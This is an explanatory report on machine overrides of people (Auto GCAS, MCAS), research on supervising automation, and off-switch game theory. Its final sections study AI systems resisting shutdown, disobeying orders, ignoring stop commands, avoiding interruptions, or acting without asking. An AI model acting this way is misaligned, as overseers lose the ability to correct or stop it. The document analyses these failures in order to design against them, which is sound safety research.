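The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority, which Shapiro lists in *Point of Recovery* as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks below the other two. *Do no harm* means that the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. *Do not interfere* means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.

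The system often has to do nothing. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a component it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If the system shuts itself off because of a fault, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it.

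The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre, start one by hand or switch the whole system off. The pilot can also choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the safety buffers for very low flying and gives less protection.

Pilots can switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this helped to win their trust. Pilots who cannot trust a system have other ways of getting rid of it, such as persuading the Air Force not to install it. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that helped to develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If annoyed pilots switched it off for a quarter of their flying time, that figure would fall to about 74%. A system that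 activated less readily and could prevent only 90% of these deaths, but stayed on, would save more pilots.

### Waiting until a pilot would have acted

Auto GCAS avoids unwanted activations mainly by acting very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they were no longer comfortable continuing. The designers measured how much time was then left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the limit. If the system activates with less than 1.5 seconds left, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already.

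A dive that continues until the system activates is therefore probably unintentional. Two seconds earlier, the pilot might be deliberately attacking a ground target, but hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose by the time the system acts. The system doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or distracted.

A warning at that point would help little, because the 1.5-second reaction time assumed in earlier examples would use up the time left. Auto GCAS waits only while a tested escape is still possible, whereas Uber's test car waited a fixed second before braking, whether or not braking would still work afterwards.

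The drawback is a small margin for error. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 265 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the map, the position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to be accurate. According to Shapiro, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure by autumn 2010. That record is statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it begins, but weaker evidence that the system will recognise every dive that requires it.

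### Twelve aircraft, or fifteen

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service. These are the latest figures, but Hobbs and Li gave the same ones in 2023, so either the system has saved no more F-16 pilots since then or the count has not been updated.

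The Air Force's own most recent figure seems to date from 2022, when it counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by the system. By then, about two-thirds of its F-16s, nearly all its F-35As and all its active F-22s had some version of it. AFRL's undated page gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. None of these counts includes an F-35.

The numbers differ partly because a "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Investigators make this judgement from flight data, head-up display recordings and interviews. In Arizona, the instructor learned only from the recording whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft. Both Nevada pilots woke during the recovery and helped to pull up, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late without the system.

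The three F-22 cases are less clear. The Safety Center counts them all, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from Alaska in 2020, when a disoriented pilot was diving upside down at about 600 mph. In a 2016 case, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not known how low the aircraft was. It may be right to count the case, but as a success for the warning rather than for an automatic override. Lockheed Martin also lacked the data it would normally use to check the F-22 cases.

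Even on the strictest count, the system has done better than the Air Force expected. Shapiro reported an Air Force prediction that it would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Its failures are harder to assess, because there seems to be no public count of unwanted activations or of crashes it should have prevented, but Thuloweit mentions that the test squadron was working on fixes for problems found in the field.

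Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its newer F/A-18s. For its older F/A-18s, the Navy developed a related system that gives warnings first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 16 test flights flown to check that it would not activate unnecessarily.

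### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor measured too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the *angle of attack*, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false sensor reading had activated MCAS.

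The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) points out that MCAS would act on that sensor's reading even when the other sensor gave a very different one. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two readings differed by about 21 degrees.

Using both sensors is not as simple as it sounds, because designers must decide what happens when they disagree. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) argues that the answer depends on which failure they most want to prevent. Suppose that on any flight each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading far too high and the same chance of reading far too low, independently of the other:

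| MCAS activates if | Chance of a false activation | Chance of missing a real need |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen sensor reads high | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Either sensor reads high | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Both sensors read high | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The last rule was clearly better for MCAS, because a false activation close to the ground could destroy the aircraft, and pilots had other protection against flying too slowly or with the nose too high.

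A single false activation would not necessarily have been fatal. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, and the pilots could move it back with switches on their control columns. But if the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. If a crew corrected only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the tail would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

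US certification guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds, by which time the tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor causes. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.

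The Lion Air crew also had little chance of recognising MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. They could have stopped it with two switches that cut off the electric motor moving the tail, but to work out that they needed to, they had to diagnose a system they had never heard of. The previous evening, another crew had used the switches after the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely.

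By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the crew used the switches to turn off the motor that moved the tail. They then had to move it with a hand wheel, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Reducing thrust sooner might have saved them, but a cancel switch should not leave pilots with a control they can't move.

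Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can push the nose down, so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

### When a machine should overrule a person

On a simple calculation, an override is worthwhile if

**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

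where p is the chance that the danger is real when the machine acts, B the harm it then prevents, and C the harm done by a needless intervention. If a crash is 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary climb, Auto GCAS would be worthwhile even if only one activation in 1,000 were necessary. Its designers were right to aim for far fewer false alarms, because the calculation assumes that pilots leave it on. For MCAS, a needless intervention could itself cause a crash, so it had to be right much more often.

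Auto GCAS also makes an unusually easy decision, because the ground is fixed and mapped, and almost no pilot wants to hit it. A Patriot battery has to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy, which is much harder and can depend on facts its radar cannot detect. The same late, automatic response would be harder to justify for a Patriot, however well engineers had tested the missile.

Pilots still need a way to cancel a recovery, but a disoriented pilot could cancel one that was correct. The Aviationist reports that spatial disorientation, in which a pilot may feel level while diving upside down, is the most common cause of Auto GCAS rescues. Removing the override would prevent that mistake, but it would leave an alert pilot unable to stop the system if it failed. Keeping the override seems the smaller risk, because Auto GCAS activates so rarely and its manoeuvre is so familiar to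 pilots.

That balance changes when the monitor supervises software instead of a pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that the same kind of monitor can supervise complex flight software whose safety is hard to verify. On an aircraft with no pilot, nobody on board could cancel a false recovery, so the monitor would have to detect its own faults more reliably than one with an alert pilot to correct it.

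## Experiments on people who supervise automation

F-16 pilots fly by hand for much of a flight, so they have recent practice when they take back the controls after an automatic recovery. Someone who supervises a robot that rarely fails gets hardly any practice at controlling it. Psychologists have tested how well such supervisors take over when the machine fails, how many seconds they need, and whether people are willing to switch a robot off.

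### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and they have to take over when the machine fails. They then need more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the process, but the automation has taken away the everyday work that kept them skilled.

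An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to act quickly after a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

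Watching for the failure is hard too. Bainbridge cites the same kind of vigilance research as Cummings and concludes that alarms have to detect the failure. Somebody must then notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person has "an impossible task" in checking a computer that decides faster and weighs more information than any human could. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer that judgement when the two disagree. The objection is too pessimistic for many robots, because a bad result can be much easier to recognise than a good decision is to make. Uber's operator didn't need to understand the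 car's path planning to see a woman in the road, though the Patriot crews had no direct view of their targets.

Supervisors get less practice as automation becomes more reliable. If a supervisor works 1,600 hours a year with a machine that needs help once every 100 hours, they get 16 chances to practise. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, the supervisor gets fewer than two. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, though a company that has just paid for automation is unlikely to agree.

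*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the same kind of argument to the specialists who try to fix these problems. They tend to treat variation in how people work as a weakness to remove through training, procedures and design, yet few of those remedies would work without that variation. Bainbridge had noticed a similar irony in how operators were trained to follow instructions and then expected to think for themselves in situations the instructions didn't cover.

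### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and from examples, and did not measure how much performance suffers. A group of engineering psychologists tried to do so in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a machine as more automated if it did more of a given task or took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action rather than just analysing information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the result with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. ("DOA" is short for degree of automation.)

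Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the rankings. A correlation of +1 means the score always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
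| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing the current state of the system and of the automation, and what is likely to happen next. One experiment in the meta-analysis tested its role by having an expert system, a program that gives advice, automate a navigation task and then fail. Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The experimenters thought the most likely reason was that people using the program had gone from actively working with the information to passively receiving it.

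The losses seemed to grow most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between this change and performance after a failure was −0.90. This fits the idea that people stay aware of a situation by making decisions about it. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is based on very little evidence.

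The correlations measure how consistently performance fell, but not by how much. The size of the drop matters because a machine whose failures are harder to recover from can still be safer if it fails less often. Suppose one machine fails ten times a year and its supervisor recovers from 95% of the failures, leaving one unrecovered failure every two years. A more automated machine fails once a year, but its out-of-practice supervisor recovers from only 70% of failures, leaving one unrecovered failure about every three years. The second machine is the better choice despite a clear lumberjack effect, but it would be the worse choice if it failed twice a year.

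The results for drones were less consistent. In one experiment on planning drones' routes, more automation made routine performance worse. In another, people supervised several drones at once, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to their routine performance or situation awareness. These results give little support to companies that want one person to supervise dozens of vehicles.

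### A test with nuclear plant operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computer system that helped them carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked by hand in one condition and with three different degrees of automation in the others.

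Operators with more automation handled failures no worse than those with less, and their situation awareness was better on one measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, but deny that this experiment was a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the operators' computer support system kept working. They expect automation to harm people's performance more when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each group may have been too few to reveal a difference. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that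 without knowing whether a valve is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them more out of touch.

The reply is convincing on the narrow point, since an experiment in which the automation worked can't show how people cope when it fails. The experiment is still useful to a designer, because in many emergencies something goes wrong in the outside world while the software keeps working, and more help from software did not make trained crews noticeably worse at dealing with that. It has little bearing on an accident like Uber's, in which the software had failed to recognise the danger.

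Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave unpredictably. This seems a reason to test each system with the people who will use it, but not a reason to ignore laboratory experiments. The US nuclear regulator draws on several kinds of evidence: controlled experiments with licensed operators, records of their training sessions, and laboratory studies of novices. Each has weaknesses. Students are cheap enough to recruit for large experiments, but they have no professional skill to lose, so studies of them can't show what happens to a pilot or a plant operator after five years of watching a screen.

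### How long drivers take to take over

Response times are easier to compare across experiments than situation awareness. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until a hazard appeared or the car asked the driver to take over. The takeover time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

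The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Difference between the two conditions | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s | Six or more studies |
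| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s | Six or more studies |
| Request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s | Six or more studies |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Six or more studies |
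| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The first row shows an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, because people with more time tend to use it. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but did it better, so a slow takeover is not always a bad one. Zhang and colleagues measured only how soon the driver acted, so a driver who swerved into the next lane after one second would improve the average.

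The 1.5-second reaction time used in earlier examples now seems too short for anyone who isn't already watching closely. If a warehouse vehicle is travelling at 1 metre per second towards a person 4 metres ahead, a remote supervisor who reacts in 1.5 seconds would stop it nearly 2 metres short. A supervisor who needed 2.72 seconds, like the average driver, would stop it about three-quarters of a metre short. If holding a phone added another 1.33 seconds, the vehicle would hit the person before the brakes came on. These figures are only a rough guide, because a supervisor with a finger near a button might react faster than a driver who has to find the pedals.

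Averages also obscure the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang, who worked on the meta-analysis, make this point about their own results in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). Suppose, for illustration, that drivers' times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation half as large, and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers would respond within about 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.2 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.2. A car at motorway speed (30 metres per second) travels over 200 metres in 7.2 seconds. A designer who allowed three seconds because the average was 2.7 would leave about a third of drivers without enough time. Earlier reviews had suggested allowing a fully distracted driver at least seven seconds, or ten.

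Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants might react more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, but they might also react faster because they know the experiment is about automated driving and expect something to happen. Expectation seems likely to have the stronger effect. Participants were a second faster at their second takeover, and many experiments include several takeovers in a session. A driver's first, unexpected takeover is therefore closer to the situation of Uber's operator, who had driven the same route 73 times, but even that takeover comes after minutes of automated driving rather than months.

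Researchers have not settled how much attention drivers lose in cars that steer and brake but still need supervision. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Some found that mental workload was no longer at a good level, while others found it about the same as in ordinary driving.

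### Switching off a robot that objects

A supervisor also has to be willing to stop the machine. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this willingness with 85 people in Germany, nearly all students, and a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant spent about ten minutes planning a week with the robot and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A hidden experimenter chose its replies.

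A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said that it was scared.

| | Left the robot on | Average hesitation of those who tried to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 | 10.0 s |
| Robot was silent | 1 of 42 | 4.7 s |

Whether the robot had been chatty made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People hesitated longer when a businesslike robot objected (14.4 seconds on average) than when a chatty one did (6.2 seconds), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea was more confusing from a robot that had shown no emotion before. Times in the businesslike group varied so widely that a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

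These results don't show what people would do in an emergency. The robot was harmless, nobody needed it to stop, and the experimenter had given participants a choice. Some left it on out of pity or because it had asked them to, but others gave reasons such as being curious or being free to choose. People also behave differently under instruction. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant obeyed an order to smash a small robot with a hammer, although that robot was much less lifelike. Telling staff to stop the machine whenever they are in doubt can probably overcome most of this reluctance.

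One participant who left the robot on was unsure how to operate it and afraid of doing something wrong. This fear seems closer to the real danger, and it may also have held back some of the people who walked past the stop button on the escalator near Boston. The robot's power button also caused trouble, because participants had to hold it down and a short press only made the robot give a status report. The experimenter had presumably shown them this less than an hour before, but of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed at least four. Eleven needed help. This minor detail of the experiment may be the most useful one for safety. A power button that half of users can't work the first time can't replace an emergency stop, which anyone can operate with one press.

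Designers also have no good reason to make a robot that works near people plead when somebody reaches for its off switch. Even if the plea would make only a few people hesitate, designers can avoid the problem entirely by leaving it out.

### Designs that help

Bainbridge sorts the remedies by how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. With somewhat slower failures, people can gain time with responses they have practised until they hardly need to think, but this takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. When a process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

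Practice is probably the best supported of the measures that involve people. The one-second gain at a second takeover is large compared with most of the other effects in the driving studies, although it was measured within a single experiment and may not last a year. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of every shift. In a fleet of driverless vehicles, this would make some of the driving less efficient, and a simulator might be safer. Training cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of, but it can include events that the trainee doesn't expect.

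Alerts also help, particularly ones that people can hear or feel, but they depend on the machine detecting its own problems, which Uber's car did too late. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor for unusual changes while they still seem to be working properly.

The 2014 meta-analysis points to another measure, leaving people some part in choosing what the machine does, at least where they may have to take over. This keeps them aware of the situation, but it takes time and effort even when nothing goes wrong. It can also fail if people duplicate the machine's work. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

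A machine that asks for help only when a situation is unfamiliar or risky could avoid much of that effort. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, point out the difficulty: fewer interventions may save money, but a robot that doesn't get help it needs can become unsafe. Asking about everything isn't the answer either. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of which would be wrong, and a supervisor gives the right answer 98% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

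| Questions | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected by the supervisor | Good decisions spoiled by a wrong answer | Errors avoided overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 riskiest | 15 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 14 |
| The next 150 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1 |

The first 50 questions are worth asking. Asking another 150 quadruples the supervisor's work and avoids only one more error. If the extra work lowered the supervisor's accuracy even slightly, to 97%, those 150 questions would cause more errors than they prevented. The right number of questions depends on how well the robot recognises where it is likely to make mistakes and on how tired the supervisor is, so a company would have to measure both on its own site with its own staff.

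## The off-switch game: when a machine gains by letting people stop it

The robot in the German experiment objected to being switched off because the experimenters had scripted the objection. A machine could also have an incentive to stay on without a script. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a machine's software picks whichever action best achieves a goal, shutdown usually counts as a bad outcome, because the machine can't achieve the goal while it is off.

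Resistance to shutdown is not a problem in a warehouse vehicle whose route planner takes no account of its stop button. It could become a problem in machines that plan around people's interventions or learn from them. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended the resistance. Theorists have tried to work out when such a machine would do better by leaving its off switch usable.

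### Act, switch off or wait

Russell and three colleagues proposed the standard model. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering a single action that has some value U to a person. U is positive if the action is better than doing nothing and negative if it is worse. The robot's goal is to get the person as much value as possible, but only the person knows U. The robot moves first and has three choices:

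| Robot's choice | Result if the person would permit the action | Result if the person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the probabilities the robot gives to its possible values. Switching off is worth 0, so the best the robot can do without asking is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and the person permits the action only when U is positive, the result is U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

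**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than 0 or the average of U. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9, because the person permits the good action and stops the bad one. The robot gains 2 by letting the person decide, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

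This gain depends on the robot being uncertain about U. If it were certain that U was +10, waiting for the person's decision could not improve the result. The person's decision must also be related to U. If somebody pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and the robot would do better to protect itself from the switch.

### People who press the switch by mistake

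Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

**0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e**

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Most of the lost value comes from people stopping good actions (9e), and much less from their permitting bad ones (2e). The kind of mistake therefore matters a great deal:

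| Supervisor | Good actions stopped | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |
| Wrong 10% of the time either way | 10% | 90% | 7.9 |
| Wrong 20% of the time either way | 20% | 80% | 6.8 |
| Misses half the bad actions | 0% | 50% | 8.0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 7.0 |
| Very cautious | 30% | 100% | 6.3 |

The experiments on automation suggest that complacent supervisors are common. Such supervisors give the robot no reason to disable its switch, but they don't protect anyone either. Acting at once is the robot's better choice only when the supervisor is very cautious or is wrong 20% of the time. Telling staff to stop the machine whenever they are in doubt would therefore weaken this robot's incentive to wait, although it is sensible advice for most robots.

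Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference should have limits. They say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. In their model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have.

The tolerable error rate also falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the chance of a good action in the example rises from 90% to 99%, the limit drops from 18% to about 2%. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a case in which an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like a hotel and has little to lose if the user doesn't. The assistant does better by booking without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. The answer could mislead because the user misheard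 the question, lied or didn't know what they wanted.

Neth concludes more broadly from this that the game may not make the designers' task any easier. They were supposed to be spared from specifying people's preferences correctly, because the robot would ask. But once answers can mislead, whether the robot asks depends on the probabilities it starts with, and those may be just as hard to specify. Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

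Thorstad is more optimistic about the cases that matter most, because an urgent request to shut down is itself evidence that something terrible may happen. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, and the person is wrong 5% of the time. After a stop command, the chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to nearly 2%. Continuing is then worth about −9, so the robot should stop. If the worst outcome were only −20, the robot would do better to ignore the command. The argument works for catastrophes as long as the robot's software recognises them as such.

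### Obedience and errors in the robot's model

A robot that always obeys people will carry out their mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model can do better by using people's orders to infer what they value, and sometimes disobeying. The worse a person's decisions are, the more the robot can improve on obedience in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn what the person values.

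A correct model of what a person cares about is hard to build. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out things the person cared about, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers also had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If it couldn't, the robot kept obeying. They recommend erring "on the side of obedience" for now.

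Probation catches only some errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats two different actions as the same one. The robot would appear to predict the person's orders perfectly but then carry out the wrong action. If the right action was shutting down, it could ignore the command indefinitely.

Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error, which makes the robot count a harm as a benefit. The error is present in 10% of cases, and in half of those the harm is real, so 5% of runs lose 50 points. Averaged over all runs, the loss is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that even a perfect run can earn. A stop command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better whatever it infers from the command about the person's preferences.

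Adding a separate piece of code that always carries out a stop command lets the person earn 0.9 points per run on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route where nobody can give the command, it does. Designers could give the robot as many points for being shut down as it expected to earn by continuing. This works if taking the route loses the robot points, but fails if it gains the robot even a tiny amount.

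Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the software is badly wrong. For much the same reason, factory engineers keep the emergency stop separate from the program that moves the arm. The risk of such errors seems the most important objection to relying on the game, since people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

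The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and found that asking the person may not always be worthwhile for the machine, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

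| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average result of running the code is −1. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is +2. This policy is worth an average of 1 over all four combinations. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

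If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could get every decision right, and asking would be worth 2. More generally, the study shows that when one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made it best for the machine to ask less often. So a better screen in a supervisor's control room would not necessarily lead a robot to consult the supervisor more.

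Asking less is harmless in the example because the user ends up better off. It becomes dangerous if the machine's values are also wrong, because nobody gets a chance to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the related problem that a robot with another way of learning U might disable its switch, find out U for itself and only then decide what to do.

### More than one request

The result is also weaker for real assistants, because they do more than one job. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, consider a robot with 100 rounds to play in a game based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The robot proposes an action, and the person tells it to shut down. It can infer that the action was bad, but another action might be good, so it does better to stay on and propose that one in the next round.

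One remedy is to let the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A shutdown command would then mean that no other action was worth trying either. People also find long plans hard to judge. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but answering would take up a lot of their time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. In the earlier example, the robot should stop asking once a question lowers utility by more than 2, or by more than 0.9 if the person is wrong 10% of the time.

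The failures in their examples are fairly mild. The robot stays on against instructions, but it typically drops the rejected action and pauses or asks again. That may be good enough when a robot is tidying a kitchen, but not when its gripper has caught someone's sleeve.

### Keeping interruptions out of what a robot learns

A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without calculating what its off switch is worth. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry. If each trip outside counts as one job, the interruptions reduce the average reward for those trips to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which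 its owners didn't intend.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour rather than as part of the world it is learning about. They call a robot *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

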